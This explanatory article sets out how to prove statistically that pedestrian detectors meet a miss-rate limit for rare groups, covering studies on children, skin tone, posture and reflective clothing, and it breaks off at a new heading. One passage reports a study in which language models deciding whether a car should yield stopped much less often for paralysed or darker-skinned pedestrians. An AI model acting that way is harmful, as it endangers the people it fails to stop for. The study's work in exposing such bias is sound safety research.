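# Statistical standards for showing that safety-critical AI works for rare groups of people

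## What does it mean to show that a detector is safe for every group?

A pedestrian detector is software that finds people in images from a vehicle's cameras. Automated vehicles and automatic emergency brakes use its output to decide when to slow down or stop. Most detectors are deep neural networks trained on large collections of street images in which annotators have drawn a box around each person. Such a detector can work well on most people but badly on a few groups, such as children, wheelchair users or road workers in unusual clothing. Anyone who wants to certify it as safe for every group must first decide what counts as a miss and what "safe for a group" means, and then collect enough evidence on each group.

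### Scoring a detector

For each image, the detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the network rates the contents as a person. (This score is unrelated to statistical confidence, discussed below.) Testers then compare these boxes with the ones the annotators drew. Two boxes almost never match to the pixel, as Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, so testers measure overlap (technically, intersection over union), which is the area both boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. *Bias Behind the Wheel*, a comparison of eight detectors across demographic groups by Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), follows the usual convention of counting a person as detected if the overlap exceeds 50%. This is stricter than it sounds, because a box of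 exactly the right size but a third of a width too far to the left has an overlap of only 50%, so the person counts as missed.

The miss rate is the fraction of people present that the detector misses. It depends heavily on the confidence threshold, which is the minimum score a box needs to count as a detection. A lower threshold gives fewer misses but more false alarms, so benchmarks such as *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) plot the two against each other. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on about 195,000 labelled pedestrians at several thresholds. Cascade R-CNN missed 1.2% of people when every box counted, and 10.8% when only boxes scoring 0.75 or more counted. For ALFNet, the same change raised the miss rate from 7% to 61%. A miss rate therefore means very little without its threshold, and a safety test has to use the threshold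 that the vehicle will use on the road.

Results also depend on which people are counted. Researchers most often report results on a "reasonable" subset of people who appear at least 50 pixels tall and are at least 65% visible. Feifel and colleagues show a street scene in which this filter excludes a pedestrian standing directly in front of the car. They prefer to single out people close enough to matter for braking. For a car travelling at 30 km/h, they calculate this distance as 22 metres, at which an adult appears roughly 190 pixels tall in the camera they studied.

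Benchmarks count each person once per image. Safety is better measured per encounter, meaning one approach of a vehicle to one person, counted once however many camera frames it produces. A detector that loses someone for a single frame and finds them in the next has probably done no harm, but it has failed if it finds them only after it is too late to brake. The miss rate per image can therefore differ a lot from the miss rate per encounter, and a benchmark figure can't be converted directly into a rate per encounter.

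### How an average hides a group

Suppose a vehicle encounters 10,000 people, 100 of whom use wheelchairs, and its detector misses 1% of the other 9,900, or 99 people. If it also misses 1% of the wheelchair users, the overall miss rate is 1.00%. If it misses half of them, a failure that would make the system unusable around wheelchairs, the total rises to 149 misses and the overall miss rate is still only 1.49%.

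The same arithmetic applies to real test sets. Li and colleagues labelled the age of 20,115 people, of whom only 591 were children. On average, the detectors missed 44% of the children and 24% of the adults. When those rates are weighted by the number of people in each group, the overall miss rate is less than one percentage point above the adult rate.

Reporting a separate rate for each group solves this, provided that someone has labelled the groups. Most public datasets put all pedestrians in one category, and few had labelled wheelchair users separately. *PMMA* (2026) was built to fill this gap, with more than 28,000 annotated images covering nine categories of people with mobility aids.

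### Three different claims

People who say that a detector is "safe for every group" may mean any of three things.

Showing that a detector is safe for every group may mean showing that its miss rate in each group is below some fixed limit. This limit is a performance floor, the worst result allowed in any group regardless of how well the detector works for the others. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls this kind of requirement a minimum rate constraint.

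They may mean instead that no group does worse than another by more than a small margin. This is a claim about disparity, and most technical work on fairness in machine learning concerns some version of it. Mittelstadt and colleagues object that a developer can satisfy it by "levelling down", or making the system worse for the group it served best. Their main example is cancer screening, where missing more cancers in men does not help women. They also show on a standard dataset that enforcing equal rates of favourable decisions lowered the advantaged group's rate, whereas enforcing a minimum rate for each group raised the disadvantaged group's rate until the two were equal. Much the same objection applies to pedestrian detection, since nobody benefits when a car detects fewer adults.

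The remaining possibility is that the system is at least as safe for each group as human drivers are. Regulators use comparisons with human drivers, but they don't all set the same standard for the human driver. Under the international rules that UN News (2026) reported in June, automated driving must match or exceed a competent human driver. Britain's draft principles, described in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, refer to "careful and competent" drivers, and the accompanying press release, *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026), promises a higher standard than the average driver.

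A comparison with human drivers that uses totals can also hide harm to a group. RoSPA, a British safety charity, warned in its response to the government that aggregate comparisons "risk masking important differences". Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, give an extreme hypothetical in which automation halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. Pedestrians would have good reason to object despite the lower total. Koopman and Widen conclude that safety engineers should treat safety as a set of constraints that a system must satisfy together. Lower net harm than human driving can be one of these constraints, but it cannot replace the others.

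One of the three claims can easily be true of a detector while another is false. The table below gives made-up examples in which human drivers fail to notice 1.5% of wheelchair users and 0.5% of other pedestrians in time, the limit is 1%, and the largest acceptable gap between the groups is half a percentage point.

| Detector | Wheelchair users missed | Other pedestrians missed | Both groups under 1%? | Gap within 0.5 points? | As good as humans for both groups? |
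|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9% | 0.1% | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | 3.0% | 3.0% | No | Yes | No |
| C | 1.3% | 0.4% | No | No | Yes |
| D | 0.9% | 0.8% | Yes | Yes | No |

Detector B has the same miss rate for both groups, but it is the most dangerous of the four. Detector C does better than human drivers for both groups but still exceeds the limit, which human drivers also exceed. Detector A is harder to judge because it meets the limit and beats human drivers in both groups, yet misses wheelchair users nine times as often as other people. Testing can't settle whether that difference is acceptable, because that is a question about justice.

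If every group's miss rate is under 1%, no two groups can differ by more than one percentage point, so a strict limit also keeps disparities small in absolute terms, whereas a small gap between groups does not limit the miss rate itself. This seems a good reason to treat the performance floor as the core safety claim and to add the other two where policy calls for them. A practical reason is that the human miss rate per encounter is very hard to obtain, because drivers don't record the people they fail to notice.

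### Who has to prove what

A test covers only a sample of encounters, so the observed miss rate may be above or below the true one by chance. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range of true values that are reasonably compatible with the data. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that if testers repeatedly compute 95% confidence intervals, and their assumptions hold, 95% of the intervals will contain the true value. This does not mean that one particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it.

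For a safety limit, only the upper confidence bound matters, which is the highest true miss rate still compatible with the data at the stated confidence. Suppose a detector goes through 30 encounters with wheelchair users and misses none of them. A detector with a true miss rate of 9.5% would also miss none 5% of the time, because 0.905 multiplied by itself 30 times is about 0.05. The upper bound at 95% confidence is therefore 9.5%, so the test cannot rule out a detector that misses one wheelchair user in eleven.

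A false positive is a positive conclusion that is untrue. A test's power is the probability that it reaches the positive conclusion when that conclusion is true. Which conclusion counts as "positive" depends on where the burden of proof lies, and this choice largely determines the test's result for small groups.

Fairness studies usually assume that the detector treats two groups alike and look for evidence against that assumption. Li and colleagues use a standard test and call a difference significant when a gap at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time if the true rates were equal. This is a reasonable way to discover bias but a poor way to certify that it is absent.

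To see why, suppose a detector misses 5% of wheelchair users, five times a limit of 1%. Testers record 30 encounters with wheelchair users and 2,970 with other pedestrians, of whom it misses 30. They compare the groups with Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. The difference is significant only if the detector misses at least two of the 30 wheelchair users. There is a 55% chance that it will miss fewer than two, and the testers will then report that they found no significant difference. With only 10 wheelchair users, the chance of that report would rise to 91%, so testing fewer people from the vulnerable group makes the testers more likely to overlook the problem.

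Medical researchers have known for decades that failing to find a significant difference does not show that there is none. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although its plan called for 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of detecting the difference that its investigators considered worthwhile. It found no significant difference, and the investigators declared the treatments equally effective, even though their confidence interval allowed for a gap in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points. *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) gives the general rule that an ordinary significance test can provide evidence against "no difference" but never for it. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found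 that misreadings of significance tests are still widespread, even among people with advanced statistical training.

Large samples cause the opposite problem. Khoshkdahan and colleagues note that with more than 100,000 pedestrians, even trivial differences in miss rate are statistically significant. Because significance depends partly on sample size, it is a poor guide to danger in both small and large samples.

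The remedy is to start from the opposite assumption, that the miss rate is at or above the limit. The testers reject that assumption and pass the detector only if the upper confidence bound on the miss rate falls below the limit. A false positive now means certifying the system as safe for a group in which its true miss rate is too high. The 5% cap on false positives therefore protects pedestrians, whereas in a test for differences it protects the manufacturer from an unfounded accusation of bias. The manufacturer bears the risk that a good detector will fail because there is too little data, but can reduce that risk by testing more people. Testing fewer people no longer helps the manufacturer, because ten encounters without a miss give an upper bound of 26%, while thirty give 9.5%.

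Chen, Lu and Simonetti (2023), of the US Food and Drug Administration, describe the same logic for diagnostic software in *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices*. The developer sets a performance goal in advance and compares a confidence limit with it. The study is designed to have about a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the device meets the goal, and power of about 80% or more.

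The same reversal can be applied to claims about disparity. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain equivalence testing, in which investigators state beforehand what range of differences would be harmless and then have to show that the whole confidence interval lies inside it. In one of their illustrations, two small groups show no significant difference in heart rate, yet the data do not rule out a gap of more than three beats per minute. This result should be reported as inconclusive, which the usual phrase "no significant difference" does not convey.

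### A limit of 1% in each of 20 groups

Suppose a detector must miss fewer than 1% of the people it encounters in each of 20 groups. The groups can overlap, and might include children, older people, wheelchair users, people with walkers, people with darker skin and people in particular kinds of clothing. Clothing matters because, as Koopman and Widen warn, a system trained on too few examples of people in yellow might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person.

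An encounter counts as a miss if the detector has not found the person by the time the vehicle would have to start braking. For each group, the testers must show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. This means the upper confidence bound must be below 1%, not just the observed rate. The detector fails the standard for any group with no test data.

The 1% limit is an example and does not come from any regulation. At that rate, a car that encounters a hundred pedestrians a day would miss one a day on average. Most of those misses would be harmless because most pedestrians are not about to step into the road, but a real limit might still have to be much stricter.

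## Which pedestrians do detection systems miss more often?

The evidence is strongest for children. Li and colleagues found that detectors missed children more often than adults, by about 20 percentage points. A revision of the study kept this result but removed its other main finding, a large gap by skin tone. The remaining evidence on skin tone is weak and conflicting. On test tracks, some production cars have failed to brake at night for a dummy in reflective clothing. None of the detector studies described below gives a separate miss rate for wheelchair users.

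### Children

In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, Brandão (2019) labelled each person in a standard set of street photographs as a child or an adult, then examined the published output of 33 detection methods on those photographs. The 24 most accurate methods all missed children more often than adults. On average, they missed children 1.4 times as often, a difference of about seven percentage points.

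This result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only about 41 of the 589 labelled people (7%) were children, and every method was tested on the same 41. A handful of children who were crouching or half turned away could have raised the miss rate of all 24 methods at once. A gap of seven percentage points amounts to about three children. Brandão did the labelling alone, the photographs did not show driving situations, and only two of the 33 methods were deep neural networks, so the result is now mostly of historical interest. The most accurate method missed children nearly twice as often as adults, yet it found more of the children than the runner-up did. A buyer who compared only the gaps between children and adults could have chosen a detector that missed more children.

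*Bias Behind the Wheel*, a comparison of eight detectors, provides much stronger evidence. It has gone through several versions, and the table gives miss rates from a revised one, *Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023). The first four detectors recognise many kinds of object, and the last four recognise only people. The skin-tone columns cover fewer people, all from one dataset.

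| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Lighter-skinned people missed | Darker-skinned people missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| RetinaNet | 14.4% | 44.3% | 8.3% | 4.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 5.9% | 3.3% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| ALFNet | 36.6% | 53.5% | 42.5% | 44.0% |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 61.4% | 64.8% |
| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% | 52.9% | 54.9% |
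| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 59.7% | 59.4% |

All eight detectors missed children more often than adults. Li and colleagues tested each detector separately on each of the four datasets and found a significant gap in 30 of 32 cases, without correcting for the number of tests. Cascade R-CNN had the lowest miss rate for adults but missed children more than five times as often. It missed 26.6% of the 591 children, with a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 30%, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

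Cascade R-CNN's gap between children and adults (21 percentage points) is only slightly larger than PRNet's (17). But PRNet missed children only 1.4 times as often as adults, a much lower ratio than Cascade R-CNN's. The best detectors now find adults fairly well but are still worse at finding children.

None of the eight detectors comes near a 1% limit for either age group. These rates are per image, not per encounter. A detector may get several images of a person during an encounter, but the extra images help only if its failures vary from frame to frame. For example, a small child in dark clothes in front of a dark hedge will look much the same a tenth of a second later.

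Splitting the results by driving conditions leaves very few children in some groups. Li and colleagues report that the average gap between children and adults grew from 22.5 points by day to 25.5 at night, but their percentages correspond to only 71 children at night, far too few to establish a change of three points. In the rain there were only 20. Three of the four pedestrian-specific detectors showed no significant age gap in rain, and Li and colleagues suggest that rain may slightly reduce the bias. Repeating the test on their figures shows that PRNet is one of the three. Its gap was slightly larger in rain (21.7 points) than in dry weather (20.4), and it stopped being significant because there were 20 children instead of 433. Treating a non-significant result as evidence of a smaller gap is the mistake that Altman and Bland warned about.

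Li and colleagues also worried that having so few children might distort the comparison, so they randomly discarded adults until only a fifth were left. The gap hardly changed, which is good evidence that the imbalance in group sizes does not cause it. The reruns do not reduce the uncertainty about children, because they all used the same 591 children.

### Does size explain the gap?

Li and colleagues attribute the gap to size. A smaller figure gives a detector fewer pixels, and they show that children and missed people both tend to have smaller bounding boxes. Brandão adds that children run, play and bend down more than adults, and that they are scarce in training images. These explanations are plausible, but neither study works out how much each cause contributes.

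Li and colleagues did not compare children and adults at the same distance from the camera. If the children in these datasets happened to stand farther away, part of the gap is due to that distance and would not recur elsewhere.

A detector can find children as reliably as adults who appear equally tall in the image and still be less safe for children, because a child who looks as tall as an adult is closer to the car. At the braking distance of 22 metres that Feifel and colleagues calculated, an adult appears about 190 pixels tall in their camera images. If that adult is 1.75 metres tall, a five-year-old of 1.10 metres standing in the same place appears about 120 pixels tall, and reaches 190 pixels only at 14 metres. A detector that needs 190 pixels to be reliable would find the adult in time to brake but the child eight metres too late, and a comparison that adjusts for height in pixels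 would hide this difference.

Knowing the role of size still helps developers choose remedies, such as sharper cameras or more training on small figures. It also gives them reason to test detection of other people who appear short, including wheelchair users and people who have fallen over. A performance floor applies whatever the reason for the misses, so misses caused by small size still count against it.

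### Skin tone and gender

*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) tested whether detectors work equally well for people with different skin tones. It used BDD100K, a large collection of American street images, and divided people into lighter and darker groups on the Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin by how readily it burns in the sun. The detectors' average precision was 4 to 10 points lower for darker-skinned people. Average precision is a score out of 100 that combines missed people and false alarms across all confidence thresholds.

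Almost all of this gap depends on how tightly a box has to fit. With the usual requirement of 50% overlap, eight detectors averaged 92.0 for lighter-skinned people and 91.4 for darker-skinned people. With a requirement of 75%, the averages fell to 67.1 and 55.9. A box of the right size fails this stricter requirement if it is just over a seventh of its width too far to one side. So the detectors found both groups about equally well, but drew looser boxes around darker-skinned people. A loose box may cause trouble if the vehicle uses it to judge where someone is standing, but it does not count here as a missed pedestrian.

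Some of the looseness may come from the annotations. Wilson and colleagues note that boxes in BDD100K often include umbrellas and suitcases, whereas COCO, the general image collection used to train these eight detectors, treats such objects separately. The gap under the strict requirement remained when they removed people who were partly hidden, which ruled out occlusion as the explanation.

The test sample was also very small, with 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people. The researchers estimated that confirming a five-point gap would have taken about 12,000 and 4,000, respectively. At night, the detector they examined did better on darker-skinned people, but there were only 15 of them. Khoshkdahan and colleagues nevertheless cite the study for precision 2.8% lower on darker-skinned people "in low-light conditions". That figure matches the 2.8-point gap that Wilson and colleagues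 found for one detector over day and night together.

Wilson and colleagues also tried giving darker-skinned people more weight in training as a remedy. Tripling the weight raised the strict score from 53.5 to 58.3 for darker-skinned people and from 59.8 to 63.4 for lighter-skinned people, so the gap narrowed by only about a point.

King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), a press release on the first version of the study by Li and colleagues, reported that detection accuracy was just over 7.5% higher for lighter-skinned people. It attributed the gap to training images that contain too few people with dark skin, and said the bias grew in poor light.

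In the revised version, the average gap is 0.44 points and has reversed, with lighter-skinned people missed more often. The difference is significant for only three detectors (RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN), all in that direction. At night, lighter-skinned people are also missed more often, by an average of 3.2 points. The gap between children and adults barely changed, from "almost 20%" in the press release to 20.1 points.

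Li and colleagues do not say why the skin-tone figure changed, and the press release carries no correction. The release describes the same number of detectors and about the same number of images, so the change was not simply due to a larger study. In the revised text, Li and colleagues still assert significant bias across skin tone groups, just before they give the 0.44-point gap. When they presented the work at a software engineering conference in June 2025, their abstract highlighted children, and women at night, but made no claim about skin tone.

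These results don't rule out a difference by skin tone. The 0.44-point average combines two groups of detectors with opposite results. The four general detectors missed lighter-skinned people 2.5 points more often on average, while the four pedestrian-specific ones missed darker-skinned people 1.6 points more often. CSP has the largest gap against darker-skinned people, 3.4 points. This gap is not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with anything from about zero to seven points. The two studies also share skin-tone labels, so any labelling errors affect both. Li and colleagues took the labels from Wilson and colleagues, whose training images contain the same 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people.

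CSP's night results are a real example of equality without safety, since it missed 92% of both lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people.

Gender made little difference in daylight, when the detectors missed about 17% of men and 17% of women on average. At night they missed 33% of men and 37% of women, and the difference was significant for six of the eight detectors. The night comparison by gender uses much larger groups than the night figures for children, since the main night dataset has more than 1,200 labelled people of each sex. It is worth repeating with newer detectors, because the eight in this study date from 2015 to 2021.

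### Posture and hidden legs

Khoshkdahan and colleagues calculated each person's posture from the positions of 17 points on the body, such as knees, elbows and ears, which came with their images from 31 European cities. Because they didn't have to label the images by hand, they could study about 195,000 people and compare groups that rarely come up in discussions of fairness. Their eight detectors also include three versions of YOLOv12, a general detector released in 2025.

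At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed people whose legs were straight and close together 6.8 percentage points more often than people with their legs apart or a knee bent, who are usually walking. They missed people with straight arms 4.9 points more often than people with a bent elbow. They also missed people seen from the side 6.3 points more often than people seen from behind and 3.0 points more often than people facing the camera. This is unfortunate because someone seen from the side is often crossing the road in front of the car.

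Hidden legs made a bigger difference. When an ankle, knee or hip was out of sight, the average miss rate was 21 points higher, compared with 12 points for a shoulder, elbow or wrist and 5 points for an eye, ear or nose. Parked cars hide this part of the body. The difference varied widely by detector. With a knee hidden, the miss rate was more than 33 points higher for the two YOLOv12 detectors without special training on pedestrians, but less than 7 points higher for Cascade R-CNN. These figures compare different people, and someone with a hidden knee usually has other parts hidden too, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the knee.

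Pedestrians' size in the image does not explain the posture results. Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the analysis using only people more than 110 pixels tall, and every difference stayed in the same direction. The differences between people seen from different sides grew slightly. One weakness is that the analysis measures posture from the positions of body points in a flat image, so a knee bent towards the camera can look straight.

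Posture may also partly explain some gaps in detection between demographic groups. If children crouch more, or women more often stand with their legs together, balancing the training data only by age and gender may not close those gaps.

### Reflective clothing

The studies so far tested software that researchers have released. For cars on sale, the evidence comes from test tracks, where engineers drive towards a dummy and record whether the car brakes by itself.

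Earlier research had found that automatic emergency braking reduces pedestrian crashes by day but not at night. Kidd and Spivey (2024) investigated this for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*. They drove three 2023 models (a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester) at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized mannequin crossing the road, and varied its clothing and the street lighting.

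Zino (2025), in *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems*, reports that the Honda hit the mannequin in 84% of runs and the Mazda in 88%, while the Subaru avoided it in all but one. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all when the mannequin wore reflective clothing. People were already driving these cars, and the results come uncomfortably close to the hypothetical case that worried Koopman and Widen, the construction worker in yellow. The overall collision rates cover every outfit and lighting level, so they show that two of the cars did badly at night in general, but they do not measure the extra harm from reflective clothing.

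In 2025, the American Automobile Association (AAA) tested four cars by driving them at 25 mph (40 km/h) toward a robotic adult pedestrian crossing their path, by day and by night. *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*, in the AASHTO Journal, reports that the cars avoided 60% of collisions at night, up from none in AAA's 2019 test. The effect of high-visibility clothing varied by car, helping one but making another fail to detect the pedestrian at all. AAA has a direct interest in this result because its roadside crews wear such clothing. AAA advises against relying on automation alone to protect pedestrians (Streetsblog USA, 2025).

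These tests measure whether the car stops, which is closer to safety than anything an image benchmark measures. They also avoid the labelling problem, because the testers know who or what they have put in the road. But both tests used an adult figure at one speed, and repeated runs with the same dummy in the same jacket provide good evidence about that jacket but little about the range of people and clothing at a real roadworks site. Seven cars are too few to describe the whole market, but they are enough to show that one manufacturer's result can't be inferred from another's.

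### Wheelchair users and the decision to stop

Li and colleagues left disability out of their comparison because they considered it hard to identify consistently from a vehicle's cameras. Many disabilities are hard to identify this way, but a wheelchair is easier to see than skin tone, and the annotators of the PMMA dataset were able to label mobility aids.

The posture results give some reason to think that detectors may miss wheelchair users more often. Detectors do badly on people who appear small or whose legs are hidden, and a wheelchair user sits low, often with the legs partly hidden by the chair or by parked cars. But a wheelchair also has a distinctive shape that a detector could learn, so this is a guess until someone tests it.

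Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, included wheelchair users and several other disability groups, but they studied whether a vehicle gives way to a person after detecting them. Some researchers propose leaving this decision to general-purpose language models, or to vision-language models, which also take images as input. Human drivers are a poor example for these models to learn from, since American research cited in the paper found that Black pedestrians waited 32% longer than white pedestrians for a driver to let them cross.

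The test of language models used 3,157 written descriptions of real scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. It added a detail about the pedestrian, such as age, religion or disability, and asked whether the car should stop. The rest of the description stayed the same, so any change in the answer must come from the added detail. All four models stopped less often when the pedestrian was "paralysed". Qwen-3 stopped in only 10% of these scenes, compared with a median of about 70% across all descriptions of the pedestrian. Llama-3.1 stopped in 95%, compared with at least 99.6% for every other disability description.

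This is hard to interpret. A model might infer that a paralysed person is not about to walk into the road, which would be a misreading of the scene more than a prejudice, though the person would be in just as much danger. Qwen-3 also seems to react to the mere mention of a personal detail, since it stopped for 92% of pedestrians with no stated gender and 61% of those described as female.

Yoldas and colleagues could not repeat this design with photographs, because no dataset shows the same scene with different people. Instead, they asked each vision-language model to classify the pedestrian's characteristics and, separately, to decide whether to stop. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of the people it classified as "fair white" and for none of those it classified as having dark skin. The researchers describe this test as the less robust of the two, because the classifications may be wrong and the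 scenes differ in other ways. Even the 7% is alarming, because the comparison included only scenes in which the model had already answered that the pedestrian meant to cross and that the car needed to stop.

Most of the models were small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, partly because a car would have to run its model on board. Larger or newer models may behave differently. The results mean that a vehicle could detect every wheelchair user and still fail to stop for some of them, but they do not measure miss rates.

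### People whom nobody could label

Wilson and colleagues first tried to label the skin tone of pedestrians of every size in BDD100K. They gave up when they found that even the same annotator labeled the same picture differently on different days, mostly because the pictures were tiny. They then kept only people whose boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, which means a height of about 155 pixels for a standing adult. The training images contained 4,979 such people. Three online workers looked at each one, and at least two agreed on a skin tone for 3,513. The researchers excluded the other 29% because the workers disagreed, could not tell or saw no person.

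Li and colleagues labelled age and gender only in the "reasonable" subset, which leaves out people who appear small or are largely hidden. Their two annotators agreed closely, but both judged age by physique, so they may have counted a tall twelve-year-old as an adult and a very short adult as a child. If so, some of the age gap would reflect body size rather than age.

People who are hard to label because they are far away, in shadow or half behind a van are probably also hard to detect. The published miss rates therefore describe the easier cases. In harder cases, the gap between groups might be wider, or it might disappear because the detector misses nearly everyone, as CSP did at night.

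### From research detectors to cars on the road

Jie Zhang, one of Li's co-authors, argued in the King's College London release that manufacturers usually build on the same open-source systems, so "we can be quite sure" they face the same bias. Zhang also said that manufacturers do not publish details of their software, which makes this hard to confirm. Using the same open-source systems makes a shared weakness plausible, especially one like poor detection of small figures, but we can infer little from it about how large the weakness is after a company has trained the system on its own data. It seems very unlikely that any company would sell a car whose detector misses 45% of adults, as PRNet did.

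Production vehicles may also use sensors other than cameras. Brandão pointed out in 2019 that most automated vehicles carry lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and that a vehicle gets repeated views of each person as it approaches. Both could shrink the gaps. Skin tone and street lighting do not affect lidar the way they affect a camera. But a child still returns fewer laser points than an adult at the same distance, and Brandão warned that a shortage of children in the training data could affect lidar too. Adding a sensor can also introduce new biases. Yoldas and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues (2024), who found that unbalanced training data caused detectors combining ordinary and thermal cameras to generalise poorly.

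The research results are most useful for deciding which groups to test in a given vehicle. Those groups include children, people in reflective clothing, and people whose legs are hidden. Wheelchair users also belong on the list, but because so few of the studies have measured them.

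## How many people from each group must be tested?

To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1% of the people in a group, testers need at least 299 encounters with that group, and the detector must find the person every time. A test that a good detector is likely to pass requires about 2,550 encounters. These figures assume that the encounters are independent, so thousands of video frames of the same few people are not enough. For rare groups, testers will usually have to recruit people.

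### A test that allows no misses

Suppose a detector's true miss rate is exactly 1%. It finds each person with probability 0.99, so it finds n people in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ. Testers want this probability to be at most 5%, so that a detector at the limit rarely passes by luck. Solving 0.99ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = 298.1, so they need 299 encounters. A detector with a higher miss rate is even less likely to pass. For any limit p, the rule is:

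n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

This gives 2,995 encounters for a limit of 0.1% and 29,956 for a limit of 0.01%, so a limit ten times as strict takes about ten times as many people.

The same formula gives an upper confidence bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, after n encounters without a miss. Doctors know this approximation as the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons reporting more than 30 operations without complications. At n = 30 the rule gives 10%, close to the exact 9.5%.

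*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups by age and sex. Each subgroup then has its own n. If a detector finds all 3,000 people in a test, the upper bound on its miss rate for pedestrians in general is 0.1%. If only 30 of them used wheelchairs, the bound for wheelchair users is about 10%.

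The number also depends on the confidence level. The University of York's *single event*, a statistics teaching page, allows only a 2.5% chance that a detector exactly at the limit passes, because it treats the bound as one end of a two-sided 95% interval. This raises the number of encounters needed for a 1% limit from 299 to 368. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reports that an example in ISO 21448, an international safety standard for road vehicles, uses 67% confidence. At that level, 111 encounters would be enough for a 1% limit, but a detector exactly at the limit would pass one time in three.

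Very strict limits require too many tests to be practical. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) sets an acceptable rate of one severe outcome in 10 million tests and finds that even 10 million tests with no severe outcome can't demonstrate it. The formula above requires about 30 million such tests. The paper also considers presuming the vehicle safe until the data show otherwise, but this avoids the problem only by moving the burden of proof back to the people at risk.

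### Why good detectors fail this test

A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5% is twice as good as a 1% limit requires, but it will probably fail a test that allows no misses in 299 encounters. Its chance of passing is 0.995²⁹⁹, or 22%. To have a 90% chance of passing, a detector would need a true miss rate of about 0.035%, 28 times lower than the limit.

Drug researchers face the same problem. The plan for *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, called for 1,250 patients. If none had liver problems, the rule of three would put the true rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected 16 cases in a group that size, so they added a comparison group.

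Testers can instead allow some misses and collect more data. The upper bound then comes from the exact method of Clopper and Pearson, which Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, explain for small medical studies. If the detector misses x of n people, the upper bound is the miss rate p at which the chance of x or fewer misses is exactly 5%:

Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to x

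Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n people the detector misses. When x is zero, the equation reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is the zero-failure rule.

With no misses in 299 encounters, the upper bound on the miss rate is just under 1%. A single miss raises the bound to 1.6%, although the observed miss rate is only 0.3%. A detector that misses one person needs 473 encounters in total to bring the bound back under 1%.

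The table shows several plans for a 1% limit. Under each, a detector with a true miss rate of 1% has at most a 5% chance of passing.

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if it is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 55% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 87% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% | 98% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 77% | over 99% |
| 17 | 2,546 | 91% | over 99% |

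The smallest plan that gives a detector with a 0.5% miss rate at least a 90% chance of passing requires 2,546 encounters. If the developer would accept the 80% power common in medical-device studies, 1,941 encounters with at most 12 misses would be enough. Every row protects pedestrians equally well against a detector whose miss rate is at the limit, which is a reason for the manufacturer to pay for the extra encounters.

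Choosing a plan requires a guess at the true miss rate before testing. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) suggests getting this guess from people who know the system, then looking for the smallest amount of data that is likely to succeed. For a 90% chance of passing, a detector with a true miss rate of 0.2% needs only 773 encounters, with at most three misses, while one with a rate of 0.8%, which also meets the limit, needs about 19,000. A developer whose detector is close to the limit would often do better to improve the detector than to run a longer test.

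Showing that a detector is unsafe usually takes far fewer people than showing that it is safe. If a detector misses two of the first 30 wheelchair users, its true miss rate is very probably above the 1% limit, since a detector with a 1% miss rate would miss two or more out of 30 less than 4% of the time. A short trial can therefore rule out the worst detectors before a full test.

### Adding more people after a bad result

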